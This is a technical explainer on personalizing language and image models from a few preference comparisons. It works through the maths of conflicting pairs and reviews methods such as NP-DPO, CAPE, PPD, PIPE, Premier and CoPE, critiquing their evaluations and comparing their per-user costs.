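With FSPO's synthetic users, personalization started to help between four and eight comparisons. That number doesn't apply to other systems, because some comparisons are much more informative about a person than others. Suppose one of two travel guides is accurate and the other is full of mistakes. Nearly everyone picks the accurate one, so a system learns almost nothing about Ana from seeing her pick it. Under Bayes' rule, a choice changes the estimate of someone's taste only if people with different tastes would make that choice with different probabilities.

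Kobalczyk and colleagues call a pair of responses conflicting when two reward functions prefer different responses. The share of conflicting pairs largely determines how many comparisons a system needs to tell two kinds of people apart.

### The best possible guess after one pair

Suppose half of users always choose the more helpful answer and half the more honest one, as in NP-DPO's test. Answers' helpfulness and honesty scores are normally distributed, with correlation $\rho$ across answers. A system sees one choice between two random answers and guesses which kind of user made it.

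Let $X_0$ be the difference in helpfulness between the two answers and $X_1$ the difference in honesty. These differences have mean zero and the same correlation $\rho$. The two kinds of people agree when $X_0$ and $X_1$ have the same sign, which for normal variables happens with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The share of conflicting pairs is therefore

$$c = \frac12 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi} = \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

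On a conflicting pair, the choice identifies the person's kind with certainty. On any other pair, the system has to guess and is wrong half the time. The lowest possible error is

$$\frac{1-c}{2} = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

Kobalczyk and colleagues give the formula on the right. The form on the left follows from it and is more general, since it holds for any distribution of scores.

| Correlation between the two qualities | Conflicting pairs | Lowest error after one pair |
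|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 75% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

Good qualities tend to occur together. For example, helpful answers are often honest too. Most real datasets therefore probably belong in the lower half of the table.

### More pairs, and careless answers

Kobalczyk and colleagues consider only one pair, but the formula extends easily to several. If the pairs are independent and people never make mistakes, the system has to guess only when none of the $n$ pairs conflicts, so the error is $(1-c)^n/2$.

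But people make mistakes. If 20% of choices are slips, the error rate after one conflicting pair is also 20%. A second pair doesn't help, because the two choices either agree or cancel out. Three pairs reduce the error rate to about 10%, and five to about 6%. The next table combines both effects for a population in which 25% of pairs conflict.

| Random pairs | Error with no slips | Error with 20% slips |
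|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 26% |
| 10 | 3% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 8% |

Ten careful answers are worth more than twenty careless ones.

Mistaking one kind of person for the other matters only on conflicting pairs. With $c = 0.25$ and no slips, a system without any information about the person predicts 87.5% of their choices correctly, because it is right on the three quarters of pairs where everyone agrees and on half of the rest. When conflicts are rare, telling people apart takes more comparisons but improves predictions less.

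### Why real people take longer

Real people don't fall into two known types. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, so identifying one person among 20 takes at least five questions, and one among 1,500 takes at least eleven, even if every question splits the remaining candidates in half. If 20% of choices are mistakes, each choice gives at most 0.28 bits, and the same tasks take at least 16 and 38 questions on average. Few real pairs of answers split people evenly, and a pair that separates Ana from Ben may not separate Ana from Carla.

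Identifying an unusual taste takes more evidence than identifying a common one. Suppose only 5% of people have a certain taste and 20% of choices are slips. If a person chooses in line with that taste on a pair where it conflicts with the majority's, the probability that they have it rises to only 17%. A second such choice raises it to 46% and a third to 77%, so the majority's taste is the better guess until the third. If the two tastes conflict on 25% of pairs, a person needs twelve random comparisons on average to reach three conflicting ones.

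A system can predict a person's choices well without identifying their exact type. When Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated people who valued helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness, their encoder separated the honesty and truthfulness groups less clearly. They suspect this is because the two qualities are so similar. If so, confusing the two groups would do little harm, since they would usually choose the same answer.

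### How close trained models come

Kobalczyk and colleagues measured the effect of conflicting pairs on the reward-model version of NP-DPO. In their simplest test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone preferred larger numbers up to 0.5. Above that, one kind of user still preferred larger numbers and the other preferred smaller ones. Half of all random pairs conflict in this population ($c = 0.5$), so after $n$ comparisons a perfect learner's accuracy on new pairs would be $1 - c(1-c)^n/2$.

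| Context pairs | Reward model's accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

(The paper's appendix gives the range as −1 to 1, but an impersonal model would then score 94%, which doesn't match the reported 75%.)

The reward model needed five pairs to do as well as a perfect learner could with two. The data contained enough information for a better result, so the shortfall comes from the network or its training, which lasted at most 50 updates.

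A second experiment used the helpful-or-honest population with normally distributed scores. Four reward models were each trained on data with a different share of conflicting pairs (100%, 75%, 50% or 25%). Given one context pair, all four came close to the lowest possible error, though the models trained on fewer conflicting pairs did slightly worse.

On real text from UltraFeedback, the training data mattered more. Three reward models were trained on data with 100%, 75% and 50% conflicting pairs, then tested only on conflicting pairs. Accuracy fell for all three as conflicting pairs became rarer in the context, and the model trained at 50% did clearly worse than the other two. One likely reason is that a context pair can help predict a target pair only if both conflict. With one context pair and one target, this happens in a quarter of training examples at a 50% conflict rate and in a sixteenth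 at 25%. The other examples don't train the encoder to distinguish between people.

Kobalczyk and colleagues did not repeat these tests with NP-DPO's policy, which saw only conflicting pairs.

### Asking about the right pairs

In a population where 25% of pairs conflict, a system that picks pairs at random must try four on average to find one that does. A system that can predict how each kind of person would choose could start with a conflicting pair. The usual measure for ranking questions is expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the person.

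This is different from asking about the pair whose outcome is least certain. Suppose half of all people always choose A over B, the other half always choose B, and everyone picks between C and D at random. Both outcomes are equally hard to predict, but the choice between A and B gives one bit of information about the person, while the choice between C and D gives none.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method for choosing which comparisons to show a person for a single request. A model first generates 20 answers or 40 images. UserAlign represents each possible taste as a direction in a feature space. The person compares the option that currently looks best with the one that could beat it by the most under any taste not yet ruled out. Each choice rules out every taste that would have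 led to the opposite choice. The comparisons end when no remaining taste would give another option a meaningful advantage over the current best.

UserAlign needs few questions because it treats every choice as free of error. The price is that a single slip eliminates the person's true taste. With 20% slips, a person gets through five questions without one only 33% of the time. (If no taste survives, the method falls back on its single best estimate.)

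Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, apply active choice to DPO itself. In each round of their method, MPG-DPO, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the system picks two for the person to compare, then updates the policy with their choice. The system picks the pair using predicted scores for five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and the trade-offs in the person's earlier choices. If someone who values correctness has accepted a one-point loss of clarity for a two-point gain in correctness, they would presumably accept the same loss for a three-point gain. They might not accept it for a one-point gain, so it is useful to ask them to make that comparison.

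MPG-DPO beat ordinary online DPO by 1.0 to 1.7 points with the same number of questions, on two benchmarks of general instructions and across three models with about seven billion parameters. It selects what to ask about by discarding clearly worse answers and looking for open trade-offs. In an ablation on one of the models, neither step alone beat online DPO on AlpacaEval, one of the two benchmarks. A language model, Kimi K3, answered all the questions in the main experiment, so the experiment tested efficient questioning for one set of preferences and not the ability to tell people apart. The lead shrank to 0.6 points when another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, supplied the preferences and judged the results.

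### CAPE: predicting the answers to questions nobody asked

If tastes tend to occur together, a person's answer about one can help predict another. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system called CAPE. CAPE asks people directly about qualities, such as how much humour they want on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of showing them two responses to compare.

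CAPE first learns from people who have given complete preference profiles. In the version with the best results, a small linear regression for each quality predicts a person's preference from their answers about the other qualities. For a new person, CAPE asks a question, updates its predictions for the remaining qualities, and uses them to choose the next question. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to an unchanged language model, which writes the answer.

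The Bayesian updating is easiest to see in a simpler version that sorts people into types. Suppose a population is half casual and half formal, with these preferences:

| Quality | Casual users who want it | Formal users who want it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational tone | 90% | 20% |
| Formal definitions | 10% | 70% |

Before answering any questions, a new user has a 40% chance of wanting formal definitions. If the user says no to a conversational tone, the probability that they are a formal user rises from 50% to 89%. This raises the chance that they want formal definitions to 63%, even though they haven't been asked about definitions.

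Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 50 simulated users per problem. Each user cared about only two to four of the fifteen qualities that CAPE could ask about. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and judged how well they matched each user's profile. The results are scaled so that 0% is the score of an answer written without any information about the user and 100% is the score of one written from the true profile.

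| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

The reinforcement-learning system was an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned which questions to ask from a single reward at the end of each conversation. With fifteen qualities, there are 360,360 sequences of five questions, and the reward doesn't show which question helped. On the mathematical problems, the system ended up asking every user the same questions. When two users gave different answers, CAPE, which has about 12,000 parameters, chose different follow-up questions for them 39% to 62% of the time.

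The middle row of the table shows that seven points of CAPE's 12-point lead over reinforcement learning come from assuming that everyone has average preferences, which takes no questions. The five questions add about five more points. Bose and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning needs 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score. Much of that advantage probably comes from the population data too, since the population average alone beats reinforcement learning with five questions on three of the four sets.

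Choosing the questions carefully added very little. On the judge's 5-point scale, random questions scored 0.01 below the best selection rule on every set, which is within the variation between runs. By another measure, careful selection saved about one question out of six. Removing the learned links between preferences hurt performance much more, leaving CAPE close to the population average, so the benefit came mainly from what CAPE inferred from each answer.

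This depends on having complete profiles from earlier users and on new users answering consistently. The simulated users followed written profiles, and Bose and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out real people's noisy and changing preferences.

### Eight comparisons from real people

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) ran a similar test with human choices. They asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, all generated by language models. On average, two people agreed on 62.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

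Some of this disagreement is noise, but probably not most of it. Thirteen of the participants later reviewed 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and they changed 7.3% of their choices. By comparison, two people disagreed on these pairs about 52% of the time. The 7.3% figure is probably too low, because participants saw their earlier choice before confirming or changing it.

To predict a new person's choices, Peng and colleagues treat that person as a weighted mix of earlier participants, like a prototype model in which every earlier participant is a prototype. All the weights start equal. The system chooses each question by how much information it expects to gain about which participants the new person resembles, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those who would have answered the same way. For an unfamiliar pair of screens, it finds 100 similar-looking pairs in the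 data and takes a weighted average of the earlier participants' choices.

They held out each of the 20 people in turn and used the other 19 as the earlier participants. Accuracy was 61.12% with no questions and 62.05% after eight. Each person's test had 120 pairs, so asking eight questions added about one correct prediction per person. The best competing method reached 59.80% after eight questions, but most of that gap existed before the first question.

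Real participants were much harder to sort than the simple formula for two types predicts. If 38% of pairs conflict and nobody makes mistakes, the formula gives an error of only about 1% after eight random pairs. In their written reasons, for example, two people who both liked images disagreed about whether readability or visual polish mattered more. Two others who liked both images and polish disagreed about whether a screen should be simple or complete. Knowing one of a person's preferences may therefore not help much in predicting another, and with only 19 earlier participants, there may be nobody who closely resembles a newcomer.

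Predicting choices on new screens is also hard without personalization. About 70% of the participants' choices matched the majority's, so a system that always predicted the majority's choice would have scored about 70%. The actual system scored 61% with equal weights. Better predictions of what most people like could improve its accuracy by more than the eight questions did.

In a separate study, twelve new people answered eight chosen comparisons and then compared newly generated screens. The screens the system selected for them won 60.35% of comparisons against screens from three other methods. None of those methods ranked screens by weighting all earlier participants equally, so the study can't show how much of this lead came from the eight answers.

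## How does user-conditioned DPO work in image generation?

Peng and colleagues had to recruit their 20 participants, but the public Pick-a-Pic dataset already links a large number of image choices to the people who made them. The data comes from a website where people type their own prompts and choose between two generated images. Its second version contains about 58,000 prompts and 800,000 labelled pairs from some 5,000 people, an average of 160 pairs per person, compared with just over four in P-DPO's training data from PRISM. The number varies widely between people, and 824 of them supplied fewer than four pairs each.

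In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2025), Dang, Singh and colleagues used this dataset to train PPD, a user-conditioned image model. They argue that comparisons suit images particularly well because people can easily choose between two pictures but struggle to describe what they like.

### From log-probabilities to denoising errors

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In training, the network receives an image mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ and predicts the noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between the prediction and $\epsilon$.

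The DPO loss needs the log-probability of each image, which a diffusion model can't easily supply because countless denoising paths can end in the same image. Wallace, Dang and colleagues solved this problem in 2024 with Diffusion-DPO. They apply the DPO derivation to a whole denoising path, so the log-ratio becomes a sum with one term per step. They then get the steps by adding noise to the finished image, and each term reduces to a difference between two denoising errors. Write $D_\theta(y,u)$ for the trained model's error on a noisy version of image $y$, given the prompt and the person's embedding, and $D_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy image. In PPD, the implicit reward is then

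$$s_\theta(x,y,u) = -\beta\, T\, \omega_t\, \big[D_\theta(y,u) - D_{\text{ref}}(y)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level $t$. This goes into the same logistic loss as before. Each training step samples one noise level instead of all $T$, which turns the loss into an upper bound on the one for the full path. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO is the same without $u$.

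Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.20 on both images in a pair, and $\beta T \omega_t = 100$. If training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.18 and raises the error on the rejected one to 0.21, the reward gap is 3 and the model gives the person's choice a probability of 95%. Errors of 0.21 on the preferred image and 0.24 on the rejected one give the same probability, even though the model has become worse at both, because the loss constrains only the reward gap, as it did for text.

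### How PPD encodes four comparisons

To serve new users as well, Dang and colleagues compute the embedding from four of the person's labelled pairs. The encoder is LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the four pairs, each with its caption and a mark for the preferred image.
2. It describes all eight images and explains how the two images in each pair differ.
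3. It summarises the differences between preferred and rejected images in a written profile of the person.
4. The system keeps the model's internal state at the last token of the profile as the user embedding.

The vision-language model stays frozen, so unlike NP-DPO's encoder, it is not trained to predict a person's further choices. Generating the profile involves some random sampling, so the same four pairs can produce slightly different embeddings.

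The diffusion model, Stable Cascade, normally takes in the prompt through cross-attention. Each position in the image forms a query, compares it with a key for every word, and receives an average of the words' values, weighted by how well the keys match. PPD adds a second attention layer beside each existing one. It uses the same queries $Q$, but its keys $K_u$ and values $V_u$ come from the user embedding:

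$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_u^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_u.$$

Training changes only the added layers, which have 150 million parameters. If the embedding enters as a single vector, the second softmax covers only one key, whose weight is always 1. The layer then adds the same user-specific vector at every position in the image, much like the shift in NP-DPO's FiLM. Splitting the embedding into several vectors would let different parts of the image weight those vectors differently.

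During training, PPD randomly replaces the user embedding with zeros. Dang and colleagues do this as regularization and to keep an unconditional mode for when nothing is known about the user. As written, however, the formula gives zero values for a zero embedding. The second term then vanishes, the model is the same as the untuned Stable Cascade, and the training steps without a user change nothing. To learn general preferences, as P-DPO's generic embedding does, the unconditional mode needs a bias term or some other constant input. The code presumably has one, because Dang and colleagues also trained an impersonal Diffusion-DPO model through the same added layers, and it improved on Stable Cascade.

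### Does the embedding describe taste or subject matter?

Dang and colleagues checked that the embeddings differ between people by training a classifier to recognise the 300 users with the most pairs from their embeddings. The right person was among its top 16 predictions 90% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Embeddings made from different choices by the same person therefore have a lot in common.

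They may share something other than taste. The vision-language model receives the captions, and Pick-a-Pic users write their own prompts. A classifier could easily recognise someone who always asks for anime portraits, even without information about which portraits they preferred. Repeating the test with shuffled preference labels would show how much of the 90% comes from people's choices.

### Three simulated users

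For a test with known preferences, Dang and colleagues replaced the labels in Pick-a-Pic with those of three simulated users. Each user always prefers the image with the higher value on one automatic score:

- CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.
- An aesthetic predictor, which estimates visual appeal.
- HPS, which estimates what people in general would prefer.

In this experiment, the user embedding is [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] or [0, 0, 1]. The table gives average scores on captions from PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 test prompts. For the two user-conditioned models, each column gives scores for images made for the matching user.

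| Model | CLIP | Aesthetic | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade, untuned | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Impersonal Diffusion-DPO, original labels | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| Supervised training with the user embedding | 32.26 | 5.56 | 25.78 |
| PPD | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| A separate Diffusion-DPO model for each score | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

PPD achieves 70% of the separate models' improvement on CLIP, 54% on the aesthetic score and 77% on HPS. Dang and colleagues call its results comparable to those of separate models, which overstates the aesthetic result. But one PPD model serves all three users, and it does better than the impersonal model on every score. The impersonal model achieves 52%, 12% and 44% of the same improvements.

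Dang and colleagues also tried mixed embeddings such as [0.2, 0, 0.8], which never occurred in training. As one user's weight rose, that user's score tended to rise and the others' scores tended to fall. The added keys and values are linear in the embedding, so a mixed embedding produces a mix of the three users' keys and values. But the rest of the network is not linear, so a smooth change in the image was not guaranteed. The evidence is limited to grids of images for individual captions, such as a labradoodle in a beret teaching calculus, with no average over many prompts.

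### Real users

For the main test, Dang and colleagues chose 277 people from the training data and 192 others. PPD and Stable Cascade each generated one image per person for a caption that was not in the training data. The researchers gave GPT-4o four of the person's labelled pairs, and it predicted which new image the person would prefer. GPT-4o judged each pair of new images twice, once in each order, and the researchers discarded contradictory verdicts.

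| Users | People | PPD's win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 277 | 83% | 79–87% |
| Unseen | 192 | 78% | 72–84% |
| All | 469 | 81% | 77–85% |

There is only one comparison per person, so the verdicts are independent, but the discarded ones make the true intervals slightly wider. The gap between seen and unseen users could easily be due to chance, as one would hope with a method that computes the embedding instead of storing it. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 76% for new users, which matches none of these figures.

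The judge was working from the same kind of evidence as PPD. Both started from four of the person's pairs, and both used a vision-language model that followed the same instructions to describe the images and write a profile. If somebody's four choices happen to favour wood grain, PPD may add wood grain and GPT-4o may reward it, whether or not the person cares about wood. Dang and colleagues report that the judge matched people's real choices 83% of the time, well above the 68% to 70.5% that impersonal reward models reached on Pick-a-Pic. That figure leaves out the pairs on which the judge contradicted itself, which were presumably the hardest. (The main text names GPT-4o as the judge, but the appendix to the preprint of *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) names the smaller GPT-4o-mini.)

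A bigger problem is that PPD was compared with Stable Cascade, which had no preference training, so a model that had only learned to make better images for everyone would also beat it. The judge's instructions mention visual quality as well as style, so general improvements count. Dang and colleagues chose $\beta$ using PickScore, which estimates what people prefer on average, because they had no automatic measure of individual fit. For real users, they compare PPD with impersonal Diffusion-DPO only through sample images. The 81% therefore reflects both better images in general and a better fit to the person, in unknown proportions. Comparing PPD with Diffusion-DPO using the same judge would have separated the two effects.

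In a later reproduction, PPD had a much smaller lead, beating the untuned model 58.5% of the time. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PPD on a different image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model as the encoder, and tested it on 631 Pick-a-Pic users with ten images each. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user from ten of their pairs, then judged the images by that profile, with instructions to ignore image quality.

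With about 6,300 comparisons, that is clearly better than chance but far below 81%. Excluding image quality could account for much of the difference, as could the change of image model or a weak reproduction, since PPD was a baseline for a rival method, PAT. PAT won 63.0%. It leaves the image model frozen and adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward fitted to the person. Bai and colleagues also compared PAT's images with the untuned model's on four impersonal scores. PAT won between 45% and 52% of those comparisons, so its lead doesn't come from generally better images. They did not run this check on PPD.

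### PIPE: fitting the embedding by regression

*PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, ICML 2026) does not use a vision-language model. It treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of the rewards of $K$ base user types, with personal weights $\lambda_{uk}$, as in the prototype mixtures used for text.

Suppose one base type prefers image A with a reward gap of 2, and another prefers image B with a gap of 1. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 on these types has a net gap of 1.3 in favour of A, and picks it 79% of the time. For a new user, PIPE looks for the weights that make that person's actual choices most probable. Once the base rewards are fixed, this is a logistic regression with $K$ unknowns, which takes very little computation and doesn't require running the image model.

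PIPE then uses the fitted weights as the user embedding, so the embedding contains only information that helps predict the person's choices. PPD's embedding may also contain information about the subjects of the person's images. PIPE passes its embedding to the image model through an IP-Adapter, which PPD's extra cross-attention is also based on, and fine-tunes with the Diffusion-DPO loss.

Ryu and colleagues report win rates of 66.2% against SDXL, an untuned image model, and 63.2% against PPD. The second comparison is more informative because both models had preference training, so any general improvement from it should largely cancel out. But Ryu and colleagues describe their images as aligned with individual reward functions, and if those functions also decided the winners, the test would favour the model trained on them.

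If image quality followed a Bradley–Terry model, the two win rates, 66.2% against SDXL and 63.2% against PPD, would imply that PPD beats SDXL only about 53% of the time. Win rates don't have to fit this model, but this estimate and the 58.5% from Bai and colleagues suggest that other judges prefer PPD to an untuned model much less often than 81% of the time.

PAT fits its personal weights similarly, and Bai and colleagues tested how well such weights predict real choices. They score each image on 50 visual dimensions, distilled from about 500 attributes such as colour palette and composition, and fit one weight per dimension for each person. For people with 31 to 60 pairs to fit, the model predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.3% for a single set of weights shared by everyone. Personal weights added at least 5.5 points even for people with only 11 to 20 pairs, whereas eight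 comparisons about app screens had added about one point.

This suggests that Pick-a-Pic contains more individual taste than PAL's results implied. But the personal weights may partly reflect what people ask for rather than their taste. If everyone cares more about composition in landscapes than in portraits, someone who mostly requests landscapes would get a high weight for composition without having unusual taste. Bai and colleagues also don't say whether they kept pairs from the same prompt together when they split the data, so, as with FSPO's test on PRISM, the training and test data may share prompts.

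### Premier: a newcomer as a mix of earlier users

*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns a free embedding for each of 1,000 training users, consisting of 30 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Small networks called preference adapters combine this embedding with the prompt to produce a separate adjustment for each word. The adjustments change the scales and shifts inside the frozen image model, FLUX.1-dev, so one person's taste can affect "car" and "sky" differently.

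Premier is not a DPO method, although it appears alongside them. Its main loss is flow matching, the ordinary training loss of many recent diffusion models. With $z_0$ a liked image, $z_1$ random noise and $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$ a mixture of the two, the network learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(z_t, x, u, t) - (z_1 - z_0)\big\rVert^2.$$

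The loss uses no rejected images and no reference policy. It trains the model to imitate everything about the images a person liked, including features the person doesn't care about. If nearly all the images a person chose from had smooth shading, the ones they liked would too, and the model would learn it as part of their style. In a preference pair, both images would have smooth shading, so the shading wouldn't affect the comparison.

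With flow matching alone, the adapters learned general preferences and produced similar images for everybody. Wang and colleagues therefore added a dispersion loss, which pushes the adjustments for different users apart. They measure fit with the ViPer score, in which a model takes 20 images that a person liked or disliked and rates how well a new image suits that person. Untuned FLUX scores 0.40, Premier without the dispersion loss 0.45 and the full method 0.69. However, the dispersion loss also separates people with similar tastes, and the score falls when its weight is too high. A DPO loss needs such a term less, because two people's opposite choices on similar pairs already force the model to use the embedding.

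For a newcomer, Wang and colleagues freeze the adapters and all 1,000 embeddings, and represent the person as a linear combination:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\, e_i.$$

Training adjusts only the coefficients $c_i$, which means learning 1,000 numbers instead of the 30,720 in a free embedding. Unlike PIPE's regression, this requires running the image model, for 5,000 training steps per person. The approach doesn't require flow matching, so a developer could instead fit the same coefficients to preference pairs with the Diffusion-DPO loss.

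Wang and colleagues compared fitted coefficients with a freely trained embedding on histories of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 liked images. The coefficients gave clearly better ViPer scores below eight images, but the free embedding overtook them with longer histories. On LPIPS, which measures how far a generated image looks from one the person liked for the same prompt, the coefficients stayed ahead up to 16 images. Wang and colleagues describe the visible differences at longer histories as subtle. So restricting a new user to mixtures of known people helps most when there is very little data, and starts to make results worse after between 8 and 16 images.

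The method works better for newcomers when it has been trained on more users. In a test on 20 newcomers, cutting the training users from 1,000 to 100 lowered the ViPer score from 0.70 to 0.50, and the win rate over images from the untuned model from 88% to 71%. This may be because there were fewer embeddings to combine, because the adapters had less data to learn from, or both. The test doesn't separate these effects.

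Premier's results were less impressive on the PIP dataset, where each person's liked images vary more. It won 68.0% of comparisons by ViPer score, while Bagel, a general image model given one liked image and told to copy its style, won 65.9%. For four styles from outside their training data, including those of the games *Arknights* and *Genshin Impact*, Wang and colleagues trained a free embedding on eight images instead of using the linear combination. They wanted to improve generalization to unfamiliar preferences, which a mixture of earlier users can't represent if none of those users had similar ones.

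## When is it worth giving each person their own adapter?

A free embedding can represent a style that no mixture of earlier users covers, which is why Premier used one for game artwork. But the embedding is still only an input to weights that all users share. A personal low-rank adapter changes the weights themselves, so it can alter how the model processes a prompt. However, it requires far more parameters per person, and they have to be learned from that person's own data.

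### What an adapter can change

As in cross-attention, a language model's attention layers average the values of earlier words, weighted by how well their keys match the current word's query. A soft prompt adds extra entries to this average. If they take a share $\lambda$ of the attention, the layer's output changes from $o$ to

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,o_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $o_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average over the soft prompt alone. In the first layer, all the words of the text lose the same fraction of their weight, so their proportions don't change. Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 40% to another. If a soft prompt takes a fifth of the total, the two shares become 48% and 32%, which is still a ratio of three to two. An adapter on the query matrix can change the match scores themselves. Raising the second word's score by 1 multiplies its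 odds by 2.7 and reverses the order, to 36% against 64%.

This restriction holds exactly only in the first layer. After that, the text's vectors contain information from the soft prompt, so later layers can attend to different words, though always through the shared weights. P-DPO's vectors could switch the model between long and short summaries because the shared adapter had learned to respond to them. NP-DPO's FiLM layers also change the computation for each person, but only through scales and shifts computed from 256 numbers. A personal adapter should help most when someone needs a behaviour that the shared weights never learned, such as a writing style with its own vocabulary and sentence patterns.

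### What it costs

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with a 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix and a 4,096 by 1,024 value matrix. A rank-8 adapter therefore needs 65,536 numbers for each query matrix and 40,960 for each value matrix, or 3.4 million over all the layers. A soft prompt of ten vectors has 40,960 numbers in total, as many as the adapter needs for one value matrix.

Many systems use larger adapters. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) count 168 million parameters per person for a rank-64 adapter on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Mistral-7B. The table assumes two bytes per number.

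| What the system stores for each person | Numbers | Storage per person | Storage for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten soft-prompt vectors | 40,960 | 82 kilobytes | 82 gigabytes |
| Rank 8, query and value matrices | 3.4 million | 6.8 megabytes | 6.8 terabytes |
| Rank 64, all seven matrices | 168 million | 336 megabytes | 336 terabytes |

For rank-8 adapters, training is a bigger obstacle than storage. Li, Jin and colleagues report that training an adapter for a person with 20 to 40 survey answers takes one to two minutes on an A100 graphics processor. Training adapters for a million such people would take 17,000 to 33,000 processor hours, and some would need retraining as people's preferences changed.

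Personal adapters also make it harder to serve many people at once. A server usually processes a batch of requests together by multiplying them all by the same weights. With personal adapters, it can still do this, but it must also load each person's adapter and run a small separate multiplication for it.

### Learning from texts without a rejected alternative

The usual method is OPPU (One PEFT Per User, 2024), where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes low-rank adapters. It adds two corrections to a weight matrix:

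$$W_u = W_0 + s_1\,BA + s_2\,B_uA_u.$$

The first stage trains the shared adapter $BA$ on many people's data, so the model learns the task, such as writing headlines. The second stage trains the personal adapter $B_uA_u$ on one person's history. The constants $s_1$ and $s_2$ set the strength of each correction.

A journalist's history, for example, consists of articles and the headlines the journalist wrote for them. OPPU uses supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of those headlines. The data contains no headlines that the journalist rejected, so DPO has no preference pairs to use. Like Premier's flow matching, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate everything about the person's output, including features that they share with everyone else.

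CoPE creates the missing half of each pair. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, start with a model that OPPU has already adapted to the person. They define an implicit user reward by comparing this personal model $\pi_u$ with the shared model $\pi_0$:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

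Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is DPO's implicit reward with the shared model as the reference policy. CoPE then builds its preference data as follows:

1. For each prompt in the person's history, the shared model writes three answers.
2. The system computes the implicit user reward of each answer and picks the lowest-scoring one as the rejected output.
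3. The person's own text becomes the preferred output.
4. DPO trains the personal adapter on these pairs.

In standard DPO, the log-ratio measures reward because the KL penalty connects the two policies. OPPU's training has no such penalty. Bu and colleagues argue that a low-rank adapter still keeps the personal model close to the shared one. That is plausible after brief training at a low learning rate, but a rank-8 weight change can be arbitrarily large, because rank limits only its form.

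Rejecting the outputs with the lowest total reward may also mean rejecting long answers more often. When the shared model writes the text, the expected log-ratio at each token is zero or negative, so the total tends to fall as an answer gets longer. DPO could then teach the personal model to write shorter answers, whether or not the person writes briefly.

A more basic problem is that nobody rejected these outputs. In every pair, a human wrote the preferred text and a language model wrote the other, so training can reduce the loss by making the model sound more human in general. Using another person's text as the rejected output would emphasize individual style more. Bu and colleagues chose synthetic outputs to avoid the practical and privacy problems of using other people's data.

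### How much CoPE adds to OPPU

CoPE uses the implicit reward again when it generates text. At each step, it considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the personal model, then picks the one with the highest value of $\log \pi_u - \alpha \log \pi_0$. Suppose the personal model gives "good" a probability of 40% and "brisk" 30%, while the shared model gives them 50% and 5%. With $\alpha = 1$, CoPE picks "brisk", because the personal model makes it six times as likely as the shared model does. Without the restriction to likely tokens, CoPE could pick a bizarre word just because it is even less likely under the shared model.

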